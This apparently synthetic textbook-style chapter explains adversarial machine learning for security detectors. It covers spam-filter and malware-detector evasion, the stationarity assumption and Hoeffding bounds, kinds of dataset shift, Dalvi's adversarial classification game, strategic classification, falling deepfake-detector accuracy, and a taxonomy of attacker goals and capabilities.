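# Machine-learning detectors under attack: non-stationary data and manipulated inputs

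## Learned detectors and the assumption that data stay the same

In computer security, a detector is a program that labels an input as malicious or legitimate. Spam filters do this for e-mail, malware detectors for program files, and intrusion detectors for network traffic. A detector is *learned* if an algorithm fitted its rule to examples with known labels, instead of an engineer writing the rule by hand.

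Fitting a rule to past examples makes sense only if future inputs resemble those examples, and spammers and malware writers have good reason to make them differ. They can alter the input that a trained detector has to label (*evasion*) or tamper with the examples from which a detector learns (*poisoning*). Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them.

### From signatures to learned rules

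Older detectors relied on *signatures*, which are strings of bytes or text peculiar to a known malicious program. An analyst took the program apart to find such a string and added it to a list, and the scanner compared every new file with that list. Schultz, Eskin and colleagues explained the weakness of this method in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001). Vendors choose signatures that almost no legitimate program matches, but such signatures also rarely match malicious programs that nobody has analysed yet. Eight to ten new malicious programs appeared every day at the time, and a machine that relied on signatures was vulnerable to each one until someone had written a signature for it.

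Attackers made matters worse by slightly editing their attacks, which then did the same damage but no longer matched their signatures. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives this as a main reason why the security field turned to machine learning. Early spam filters had the same problem. They looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe", according to *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), a trade-press article. Such words also occur in legitimate mail, and spammers soon switched to "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

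A learned filter combines many weak clues instead of relying on one decisive match. In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, used probabilistic learning to build such filters automatically, and Paul Graham's online essay "A Plan for Spam" brought the idea to a wide public in August 2002. For malware, Schultz and colleagues gathered 4,266 programs, 3,265 of them malicious, and trained several learning algorithms on properties they could read from a file without running it. Their best-known result is a detection rate of 97.76% on programs not used in training, more than double the rate of a signature method. To make the comparison fair, they wrote their own signature generator and let it use only the training programs, because a commercial scanner would have had signatures for everything in the collection. Later work with more legitimate programs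 also supported learned detection. *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, by Kolter and Maloof, used 1,971 benign and 1,651 malicious programs and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.996, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly picked malicious program above a randomly picked benign one.

Signatures remained in use alongside learned detectors. Biggio and colleagues describe systems in which a fast signature check removes known attacks and a learned detector handles the rest. Learned intrusion detectors often use *anomaly detection*, where the algorithm models normal traffic and raises an alarm at whatever departs from it. Plenty of harmless traffic is also unusual, so these detectors tend to produce many false alarms.

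### A toy spam filter

A *feature* is a property of the input that the detector measures. For example, a toy filter has five features, each recording whether a certain word occurs in the message. Each word has a weight.

| Word | Weight | Frequency in spam ÷ frequency in legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| free | +2.0 | 7.4 |
| winner | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| meeting | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| agenda | −1.0 | 0.37 |
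| regards | −0.6 | 0.55 |

The filter adds the weights of the words in a message, counting each word once, and flags the message if the sum exceeds 1.0.

The weights come from counting. Suppose that the filter's maker has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and that "meeting" occurs in 90 of the spam messages and 300 of the legitimate ones. The weight of "meeting" is then

ln(0.09 / 0.30) = ln 0.30 ≈ −1.2.

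The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule. For a message that contains the words w₁, w₂, … the rule gives

ln [P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words)] = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)],

provided that words occur independently of one another within each class. The left side is the *log-odds* that the message is spam, and a word's weight is the amount by which its presence moves them. Real words do not occur independently ("free" and "winner" keep company), hence the name *naive* Bayes for this method. A full version would also add a term for each missing word, for instance ln(0.91 / 0.70) ≈ +0.26 when "meeting" does not occur. The toy filter leaves those terms out to keep the arithmetic short.

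Some messages and their sums:

| Message | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: "You are a winner! Claim your free prize" | 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 | flag, correct |
| Legitimate: "Agenda for Monday's meeting. Regards, Anna" | −1.0 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −2.8 | pass, correct |
| Legitimate: "Are you free for a meeting?" | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 | pass, correct |
| Legitimate: "Feel free to call. Regards, Tom" | 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 | flag, false positive |
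| Spam: "Cheap pills, order today" | 0 | pass, false negative |

Many real detectors work the same way as the toy filter but use far more features. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes a detector that computes a score g(x) from the features x, with a cut-off at zero between "legitimate" and "malicious". In a linear detector, such as the toy filter, the score is a weighted sum plus a constant (−1.0 in the toy filter). Neural networks compute g(x) in a more complicated way, but they also compare it with a cut-off at the end.

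### Training, testing and the two kinds of error

The builder of a learned detector starts with labelled examples and divides them into *training data*, to which the algorithm fits the rule, and *test data*, used only to score the finished rule. A *false positive* is a legitimate input that the detector flags, and a *false negative* is a malicious input that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs flagged, and the detection rate is the share of malicious inputs flagged, so the false negative rate is one minus the detection rate.

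The two errors are seldom equally serious. A missed spam message is a nuisance, but losing a job offer to the junk folder may matter a good deal. Fawcett, in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, a Hewlett-Packard Laboratories paper that criticised treating spam as a fixed text-sorting exercise, lists ways researchers had allowed for this. Sahami and colleagues, for example, flagged a message only if its probability of being spam exceeded 0.999. That is a log-odds cut-off of about 6.9, at which the toy filter would never flag anything, because its highest possible sum is 3.5. The toy filter's own cut-off of 1.0 corresponds to odds of only about 2.7 to 1 if spam and legitimate mail are equally common.

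Fawcett also calls plain accuracy a misleading measure. In his figures, the share of spam in research collections ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%, so a filter that flags every message would be 88.2% accurate on one collection and 16.6% accurate on another. The collection of Schultz and colleagues was about 77% malicious, so flagging everything would have been about 77% accurate there. The false positive rate, which they computed alongside the detection rate, makes this problem visible because it is 100% for a filter that flags everything.

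When labelled examples are scarce, developers use *K-fold cross-validation*. They split the data into K parts, train on all but one, score on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been used once for scoring. They then average the scores to estimate performance. Schultz and colleagues tested their malware detector this way, so the test programs were new to the algorithm but not necessarily written later than the training programs. Because each part is left out in turn, the detector will normally have been trained on some programs written later than ones it was tested on. The virus scanner that supplied the labels could already classify all the test programs. The 97.76% therefore measures how well the detector handles unseen programs from the same period, whereas users need to know how well it will handle future malware.

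### Stationarity and the i.i.d. assumption

The assumption that closes this gap is called *stationarity*. Let P(X, Y) be the probability distribution of inputs X and their true labels Y from which the training data come. Biggio and colleagues, in their 2014 chapter, define stationarity to mean that the data the detector receives in use come from the same distribution P. The assumption does not require knowing P.

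Learning theory usually assumes slightly more, that the examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and afterwards, comes from P. "Independent" means that knowing some of the examples gives no information about the others beyond what P already contains. *Generalization*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states that if the distribution may shift between training and use, we can conclude nothing about performance in use without a further assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

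Mail violates stationarity even when no spammer is reacting to a filter. Fawcett cites one user's measurements over a month in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. That share enters the Bayes formula above through the term ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)]. The term would range from about −0.75 to +2.2, a larger change than any single word causes in the toy filter. Such changes are a nuisance, but unlike drift that responds to the detector, they do not depend on which filter the user has installed.

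### What rests on the assumption

Most learning algorithms choose, from a family of candidate rules, the one with the lowest error on the training data. This principle is called *empirical risk minimisation*. Low error on past messages is useful only because, with enough data and a family of rules that is not too flexible, a rule with low error on a sample from P usually also has low error on P as a whole.

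Training error is a poor guide to future error when a detector is flexible enough to memorize its training data. For example, a spam filter could store every spam message in the training data and flag only exact copies, which is an extreme form of signature detection. It would make no training errors as long as no legitimate message duplicated a spam message, but it would miss any new spam message that differed from the stored ones by even a comma. Builders therefore use held-out data to estimate future error.

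How good a guide are held-out data? An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives an answer for any detector that its builder has fixed before looking at the test messages. Let n be the number of independent test messages from P and ε a margin. In the two-sided form that *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) uses,

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 independent test messages, ε is about 0.0136, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the detector's inner workings or the shape of P, so it holds for both the toy filter and a neural network with billions of weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that a margin of one point requires about 15,000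 examples if we only need to bound the deviation in one direction. Bounding it in both directions requires about 18,400.

Suppose the toy filter is tested this way on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and it misses 400 of the spam messages and flags 50 of the legitimate ones. Its false negative rate is 8%, its false positive rate is 1%, and its overall error rate is 4.5%. Hoeffding's bound places the true overall error rate between roughly 3.1% and 5.9%. The bound is much less useful for the false positive rate. Only the 5,000 legitimate messages count towards that rate, so the margin grows to 1.9 points and the bound shows only that the true rate is below 2.9%, yet a filter that loses even 1% of legitimate messages may be unacceptable. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that the bound is very loose for rates near 0 or 1. Its own test uses the sharper Chernoff bound and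 needed fewer than 10,000 samples to certify an error rate below 0.052%. Hoeffding's inequality would need more than five million samples, even if none of them showed an error.

The inequality requires a detector fixed in advance, so, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows, it can't be applied to a detector's own training data. For any one detector, only a small fraction of possible data sets give a misleading score. But training picks a detector that scores well on the data at hand, and it may pick one for which that data set is misleading. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) explains how to correct for this with a bound that covers all the candidate detectors at once. If there are M of them, adding up their individual chances of failure gives 2M·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 candidate filters and 10,000 messages, the margin widens only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. For infinite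 families, such as all possible settings of the toy filter's weights, M is replaced by a measure of how flexible the family is.

Cross-validation also assumes that the data distribution P stays the same. In addition, its K training sets overlap, so the K scores are not independent. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) shows that raising K need not add evidence when the scores are strongly dependent. The paper derives corrections that help with small samples in brain imaging, but they do not address a change in P, because all the data in the split were collected before the detector went into service.

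### When someone chooses the inputs

Spelled out, the inference from a test score to a forecast runs as follows.

1. The builder fixes the detector before looking at the test messages.
2. The test messages are independent draws from P.
3. By Hoeffding's bound, the measured error is therefore close to the detector's true error under P.
4. Messages in use also come from P, so the error in use is close to the measured error.

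When a spammer adapts to the filter, the test and the bound remain valid for P, but the messages the filter receives in use now come from some other distribution Q. The error under Q can be anywhere between 0 and 100%, however small the error under P.

The toy filter shows how large the gap can be. The highest score any message can reach is 3.5, from "free" and "winner" together. The words "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" together subtract 2.8. If a spammer adds all three to the end of every message, no spam scores above 0.7, and the false negative rate rises from 8% to 100%. The false positive rate stays at 1% because the legitimate mail hasn't changed. A larger test set would not have revealed this problem, since even a million more messages from P would only have made the 8% estimate more precise.

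Hoeffding's inequality requires the detector and the messages to be independent of each other. Training breaks that independence because the choice of detector depends on the training messages. An attacker also breaks it by choosing messages after learning something about the detector. Testing on fresh data solves the first problem but not the second, because the attacker chooses the messages after the test. Biggio and colleagues argued in their evasion paper that classical performance evaluation does not reliably measure a learning algorithm's security, by which they mean how far its performance falls under carefully made attacks.

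*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a lecture to security researchers, argues that attackers violate both parts of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The inputs are no longer identically distributed, because the attacker deliberately shifts them toward unusual ones that the model gets wrong. Inputs designed to cause such mistakes are called adversarial examples. For instance, hardly any spam or legitimate mail contains "free", "winner", "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" together, so the training data put little constraint on how a detector labels a message that does.

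The inputs are also no longer independent, because an attacker who has found one input that works can send it again and again. This does damage even if the spammer sends only ordinary spam. A spammer with an account behind the toy filter, which has an 8% false negative rate, can see which messages arrive. Trying ordinary spam messages one after another, the spammer needs 12.5 attempts on average to find one that passes, and every copy of that message will then pass too. Hoeffding's bound is no help here, because a million copies of one message count as a single observation, and for n = 1 the formula gives a margin of 136 percentage points.

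## Data that change in response to the detector

Mail changes for many reasons, most of them unrelated to spam filters. For example, people change jobs and shops start newsletters. *Natural drift* is change that would have happened whatever detector was in use. *Adversarial drift* is change in response to the detector, as when a spammer adds harmless-looking words to get past the toy filter.

### Kinds of natural drift

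Researchers have often used one name for several kinds of drift and several names for one kind. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the competing definitions and proposed a common set. They define *dataset shift* as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(x, y) of features x and label y, and distinguish three main kinds.

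| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(x) | The chance that a given input is malicious | Cardholders buy more online, but a given pattern of purchases is as likely to be fraud as before |
| Prior probability shift | The share of each class, P(y) | The distribution of inputs within each class | The share of spam rises, but spam and legitimate mail each read as before |
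| Concept shift | The relation between input and label | The mix of inputs, or the share of each class | Colleagues write "call" where they used to write "meeting" |

The definition of concept shift depends on whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. In medical diagnosis, a disease causes its symptoms, so the label causes the inputs. Mail is similar, since a sender decides to advertise pills and then chooses the words. For such problems, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within a class, while P(y) stays the same. For example, if the share of legitimate messages containing "meeting" falls from 30% to 10%, the word's correct weight in the toy filter changes from −1.2 to ln(0.09 / 0.10) ≈ −0.1, and the old weight counts far too strongly in a message's favour.

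A spammer who adds "meeting" to every message also changes P(x | spam) and leaves P(y) alone, so this too is concept shift. A spammer who just sends more mail causes prior probability shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write that an adversary can introduce any kind of dataset shift. Their scheme classifies shifts by which probabilities change, so it doesn't separate natural from adversarial drift, which differ in cause. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind because changes in the concept are "external to the learning procedure". That is true when colleagues change their vocabulary, but not when a spammer does so after studying the filter.

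### Drift as a function of the detector

Learning algorithms for concept drift, which predate game-theoretic work on spam, typically retrain on recent examples or give old ones less weight. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued in *Adversarial Classification* that these algorithms are not enough to handle an adaptive attacker, because they let the data-generating process change over time but "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself".

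This difference matters even if the algorithm retrains, because data collected under one filter can mislead us about how another will perform in use. Under natural drift, next month's mail will follow some distribution Q whichever filter we install. We may not know Q, but we can compare any number of filters on one sample from it. Under adversarial drift, each filter f has its own distribution Q(f). Suppose the toy filter has been in use for a month and every spam message now ends with "agenda". A rival filter that flags "free" together with "agenda" will do very well on that month's mail, but spammers will drop "agenda" as soon as the rival goes into service.

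Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, show with a small example how a detector shapes the attacks on it. Inputs have two yes-or-no features. The legitimate training example is (1, 1) and the malicious one is (0, 0). If the detector accepts any input with at least one feature equal to 1, an attacker can use (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The defender can block (1, 0) by requiring the second feature and (0, 1) by requiring the first, but an attack at (1, 1) looks exactly like legitimate data. A stricter detector that requires both features is harder to get past by guessing, but every attack that succeeds against it must use (1, 1), and retraining on these two features cannot distinguish those attacks from legitimate data.

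Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three characteristics of adversarial drift. Only malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed detector, and it is intended to defeat that detector. The dependence on the detector is the essential characteristic. Legitimate senders can also respond to a filter. For example, a shop whose newsletter keeps landing in the junk folder may stop writing "free". The terminology is not settled. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) uses "adversarial concept drift" for poisoned data that imitate a real drift and so mislead a detector as it adapts.

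### The game between filter and spammer

Dalvi and colleagues formalized the dependence as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Let x be the features of an input and y its true class, + for malicious and − for legitimate. Classifier chooses a rule C that assigns a label to every input. Adversary chooses a rule A that replaces each malicious x with a disguised version A(x) and leaves legitimate inputs unchanged.

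Both players have utilities and costs. Classifier receives U_C(label, y) for each labelled input and pays Vᵢ to measure feature i. Adversary receives U_A(label, y) and pays W(x, x′) to turn x into x′, which is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. Each player wants to maximise an expected value:

Classifier: Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

Adversary: Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

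The outer sums run over all inputs and classes, and the inner sum runs over the features that Classifier measures. In the spam experiments, Classifier gets 1 for every correct label, −1 for a missed spam message and −10 for a legitimate message flagged as spam (−100 or −1,000 in other runs). Adversary gets 20 for every spam message that gets through and nothing otherwise. Measuring a word takes almost no effort, so the experiments don't test the inner sum.

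A natural approach is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Finding one is generally intractable here because the number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, so Dalvi and colleagues let the players take turns instead.

1. Classifier trains a naive Bayes filter as if nobody tampered with the mail.
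2. Adversary computes the best disguises against that filter.
3. Classifier computes the best filter against those disguises.

In step 1 the utilities determine the cut-off. The filter flags a message if the odds that it is spam exceed

[U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)] / [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)].

With a penalty of 10, the cut-off is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, or 1.7 in log-odds. With a penalty of 1,000, the log-odds cut-off rises to 6.2.

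In step 2, Adversary looks at the *gap*, the amount by which a message's log-odds exceed the cut-off. Each possible feature change closes part of the gap at some cost. The lowest-cost set of changes that closes the whole gap gives the *minimum cost camouflage*, which Adversary uses only if it costs less than the gain from getting the message through. Finding this set is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to discrete steps so that dynamic programming can find a solution to any precision they choose.

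A spam message that contains "free" and none of the toy filter's other four words scores 2.0, above the cut-off of 1.0. If all words are equally easy to add, the spammer can start with "meeting", which has the most negative weight. Adding that one word lowers the score to 0.8, and the message passes.

For step 3 Classifier needs the distribution of malicious inputs after the disguise. P(+), P(−) and P(x | −) are the same as before, and only P(x | +) changes. Its new version is

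P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over all x with A(x) = x′.

The probability of seeing x′ in spam, P_A, is the sum of the probabilities of all the spam messages that Adversary would turn into x′, including x′ itself if Adversary would leave it unchanged. The adversary-aware classifier uses P_A in place of P(x | +) and otherwise decides as before.

To see the effect, take 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and suppose the following counts, which agree with the toy filter's weights.

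| Toy-filter words in the message | Spam before the disguise | Spam after the disguise | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 185 | 0 | 25 |
| "free" and "meeting" | 22 | 207 | 10 |

The original filter flags "free" on its own and passes "free" with "meeting", so it misses all 207 spam messages in the table after the disguise. The aware filter flags "free" with "meeting", because the log-odds for that combination are now ln(207 / 10) ≈ 3.0, well above the cut-off. It passes "free" on its own, which has become a sign of legitimate mail. It catches all 207 spam messages and has 10 false positives instead of 25.

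### The experiments on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections of mail. They report error counts for one of them, Ling-Spam, which consists of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. To disguise a message, the spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the errors were as follows.

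| Spam | Naive Bayes: missed spam | Naive Bayes: false positives | Aware classifier: missed spam | Aware classifier: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Words added | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Characters added | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Naive Bayes missed a fifth of the spam before the attack and all of it after words were added. The aware classifier brought the share missed under attack back to a fifth. The classifier's average utility per message, which is the players' own measure, was 0.93 for naive Bayes on untouched mail, 0.66 for naive Bayes under attack and 0.94 for the aware classifier under attack. The small gain over 0.93 comes from the false positives, which disappear for the same reason as in the toy example.

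Synonyms disguised spam less effectively than added words did, but the aware classifier recovered less of the loss and still missed 34% of the spam. This is probably because added words leave the original sales talk in place, while a synonym replaces a word that identified the message as spam. With a false-positive penalty of 1,000, the aware classifier missed 229 of the 481 messages with synonyms, while naive Bayes missed 414.

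Dalvi and colleagues also imitated natural drift by training on Ling-Spam and testing on their other collection, Email-Data, whose 642 legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. They left class proportions out of the calculation because these differ greatly between the collections. Both naive Bayes and the aware classifier did only marginally worse than when trained on Email-Data. The change of collection therefore did naive Bayes little harm, although twenty well-chosen words per message disabled it. This comparison shows that the amount of change is a poor guide to the harm it does. But this is only one pair of collections, and other natural changes could be much more damaging.

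### Why the repeated game oscillates

In the repeated version of the game, the adversary trains a new naive Bayes model each round on the labels that the current filter assigns, and uses that model to choose the next disguise. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, with an adversary that added words to its messages. The aware classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never reached an equilibrium, and the utility alternated between two values.

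In the toy filter, "meeting" has a weight of −1.2 in one round, so spammers add it to their messages. Suppose 90% of spam then contains the word, while 30% of legitimate mail does. A model trained on that round gives it a weight of ln(0.9 / 0.3) ≈ +1.1, and spammers switch to "agenda". In the next round, "meeting" is rare in spam again, so its weight returns to −1.2 and spammers use it again. The cycle depends on each model being trained only on the latest round. A filter trained on several rounds would have examples of spam with both words, and might break this particular cycle.

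In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton argued that the contest between attacker and defender can settle because both sides lose something by changing. A stricter filter blocks more legitimate mail, and a spammer who distorts a message gets fewer customers from it. In their model, the attacker moves first by choosing a transformation of the malicious class, and the defender responds with the best classifier. At equilibrium, neither side has a reason to change.

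They simulated this with six numerical features. With both kinds of error weighted equally, an attacker who changed nothing had an expected profit of 0.19 per malicious input. If transformations carried no penalty, the attacker could raise this to 0.50. If profit fell steeply with the amount of change, the best transformation the search found gave 0.20, barely more than changing nothing. The data were artificial and the attacker could use only linear transformations, so the figures are weak evidence about actual spam. But they do support choosing features that are hard to fake. The same paper gives the sender's IP address as an example, in contrast to the words of a message.

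### What the full-information assumption costs

The result of 93 missed messages depends on both players knowing a lot. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows all the other's utilities and costs, that Adversary knows the naive Bayes model exactly but doesn't suspect a countermove, and that Classifier knows Adversary will choose the optimal disguise. They also assume clean training data. They designed the experiments so that all these assumptions held.

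In the toy example, the aware filter can fail if it is designed around a wrong guess about the spammer. Suppose the spammer wants to add as few letters as possible. "Agenda" is shorter than "meeting" and also lowers the score enough, because 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 does not exceed the cut-off. All 185 messages now contain "free" and "agenda". The aware filter was designed for a spammer who adds "meeting", so its estimate for this combination is unchanged and it passes every message. A spammer who uses no disguise also gets through. The aware filter's design assumes that no rational spammer would send "free" on its own, so it sets the probability of such spam to zero and passes it, although the original filter would have caught it. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries often act suboptimally and leave the matter to future work.

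In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) call the assumption of common knowledge unrealistic in security and replace it with probability distributions over the attacker's utilities and beliefs. Their classifier draws many possible attackers at random and computes the best attack for each to estimate how likely each disguise is. The formula for P_A then weights each original message x by the probability that an attacker would turn it into x′, whereas with full information each weight is 0 or 1. If "agenda" had a 20% chance, the expected number of the 185 messages arriving in that form would be 37. This method protects against a moderately wrong guess about the attacker, though somebody still has to choose the distribution of possible attackers.

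### Strategic classification and performative prediction

People can change their data in response to a classifier without being hostile. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) open with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household is highly correlated with a child's success at school, but if a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this *gaming* and stress that it need not be dishonest or against the rules.

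Their game also has two players. Jury publishes a classifier f that gives each input x either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant then changes x to Δ(x) at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). If h(x) is the correct label of the original input, the payoffs are

Jury: P[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))].

Acceptance raises a contestant's payoff from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, so a rejected contestant changes the input exactly when some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. Suppose that children from households with at least 100 books do well, that no others do, and that a book costs 0.05. Families will then buy up to 39 books to get their children in, so a school that knows this should require 139. A family with 100 books will buy the other 39 for 1.95, but a family with 99 would need 40, which cost 2. The school, which plays the role of Jury, makes no errors, but deserving families with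 fewer than 139 books have to buy some they have no use for.

In strategic classification anyone may move, including people whom the classifier ought to accept, whereas in the game of Dalvi and colleagues only malicious inputs move. The earlier game is limited because its legitimate side cannot respond. Hardt and colleagues instead criticize it as zero-sum and therefore ill suited to cases where both sides gain, such as a good student entering a good college. That criticism doesn't quite fit, since Dalvi's utilities are not zero-sum. When spam gets through, Adversary gains 20 and Classifier loses 1, and when a legitimate message arrives, Classifier gains 1 and Adversary gets nothing.

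The mathematics of strategic classification does not assume hostile intent, though Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method outperformed a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming. The model requires a cost function and usually assumes that the contestant knows the classifier f exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what happens when the contestant has to estimate f from examples.

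*Performative prediction*, which Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced in 2020, is broader still. The distribution D(h) over inputs and outcomes depends on the deployed model h. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says that the choice of h may change the distribution "essentially arbitrarily". A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is measured on the distribution it produces. A model h is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(h), so retraining on the data h produced would not change it. The oscillation on Ling-Spam is a case of retraining that never reaches a performatively stable model.

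D(h) covers manipulation by spammers and ambitious parents, and also responses from people who aren't trying to influence the model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the examples of stock-price forecasts that guide traders and forecasts of illness severity that guide treatment and so affect the patient's chance of survival. In these examples the outcome itself changes, whereas a disguised spam message is still spam and keeping books in the attic doesn't help a child learn more.

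The drawback of this generality is that, according to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, all existing methods for finding a performatively optimal model needed strong assumptions about how the distribution responds. Dalvi's feature-changing costs and Hardt's cost function are such assumptions. For a detector, then, the responder's hostility matters less than what a response costs and how much the responder knows. Hostility does affect what the designer should want, because a school may not mind if parents buy books that their children read, while a spam filter's owner has no use for better-disguised spam.

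### A hard case: detectors of deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video generated or altered with AI to look or sound real. Deepfake detectors have done very well on academic test collections but badly on fakes in circulation. The makers of deepfakes may be evading the detectors, or they may just have newer tools.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the best-known measurements in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and of the detection site TrueMedia.org had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. They ran publicly available detectors on this material and on the older collections that the detectors' developers had used for testing. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, was close to 1 on the older collections. On the 2024 material it was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for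 audio and 45% lower for images, and no public detector scored above 0.58 without further training.

Chandra and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outdated test and training data. Many older collections contain fakes made with superseded techniques, before image generators such as Stable Diffusion and commercial voice cloning were widespread. This would be natural drift, since the companies that build generators want convincing output whether or not anyone runs a detector on it.

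Several details of the study fit that explanation. The genuine material, which makers of fakes don't influence, changed too. It came from 88 websites and, together with the fakes, covered 52 languages, whereas the older collections were much more uniform. People also tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection contains more hard cases than a random sample of the internet would. The detectors for video, audio and images work in quite different ways, yet their performance all declined by about the same amount. It would be surprising if the people who made these fakes had studied all of them.

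Commercial detectors did better than the public ones, although *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy. This is only weak evidence against evasion as the main cause. One might expect evasion to hurt commercial detectors most, since customers use them, but vendors may also have trained them on more recent fakes, which would hide the effect.

None of this rules out evasion. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* also cites a benchmark by the identity-verification company Sumsub in which simple quality manipulations defeat most public detectors. Someone might reduce a video's quality to get it past a detector, but social media sites also routinely compress videos. The resulting files could be identical, so we could not tell from the file alone which kind of drift had occurred.

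Many deepfakes are meant to deceive, but usually to deceive human viewers, so hostile intent doesn't show that they were made to evade detectors. Evidence of evasion would have to show that the fakes depend on the detector. For example, researchers could compare two equally accurate detectors, one that a large platform uses and one that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. If new fakes got past the platform's detector much more often, that would point to evasion. If both detectors got worse by a similar amount, that would suggest new generators, though not conclusively, because a disguise that works against one detector may also work against another. Deepfake-Eval-2024 doesn't make this comparison. From the evidence it does contain, most of the fall in performance seems to come from natural drift and a harder, more varied test, with an unknown contribution from evasion.

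## Describing the attacker: goal, knowledge and capability

The toy filter misses 8% of ordinary spam, but it misses all the spam from an attacker who adds "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" to every message. Neither figure matters to a shopkeeper who wants to cause false positives, so that a competitor's orders land in the junk folder. We can't judge whether the filter is secure without stating what we assume the attacker wants, knows and can do. These assumptions form an *attacker model*.

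Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, follow ordinary computer security practice by first stating the security goals and describing the likely attackers. They give a detector two goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from whatever the detector protects, and false negatives violate it. The availability goal is to keep attackers from disrupting normal operation, and false positives tend to violate it. A filter that flags every message meets the integrity goal but fails the availability goal.

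### Three axes

The same group had already sorted attacks along three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). The first is *influence*. A *causative* attack, such as poisoning, alters the training data, while an *exploratory* attack, such as evasion, exploits the trained detector's mistakes without affecting training. The second axis is the type of *violation*, either integrity or availability. The third is *specificity*, which runs from *targeted* attacks on one or a few inputs to *indiscriminate* attacks, where any error of the right kind serves the attacker's goal.

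| | Integrity: malicious input gets through | Availability: legitimate input doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | A spammer sends harmless messages containing the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to pass them | An attacker sends spam full of everyday words, so that the filter learns to flag ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | A malware author tries versions of a malicious PDF on a detector until one passes | Someone sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the replies bury the victim's real mail |

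Each cell has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, which makes eight classes. In the causative integrity cell, for example, the attacker may want to get one particular advertisement through (targeted) or any of many variants (indiscriminate).

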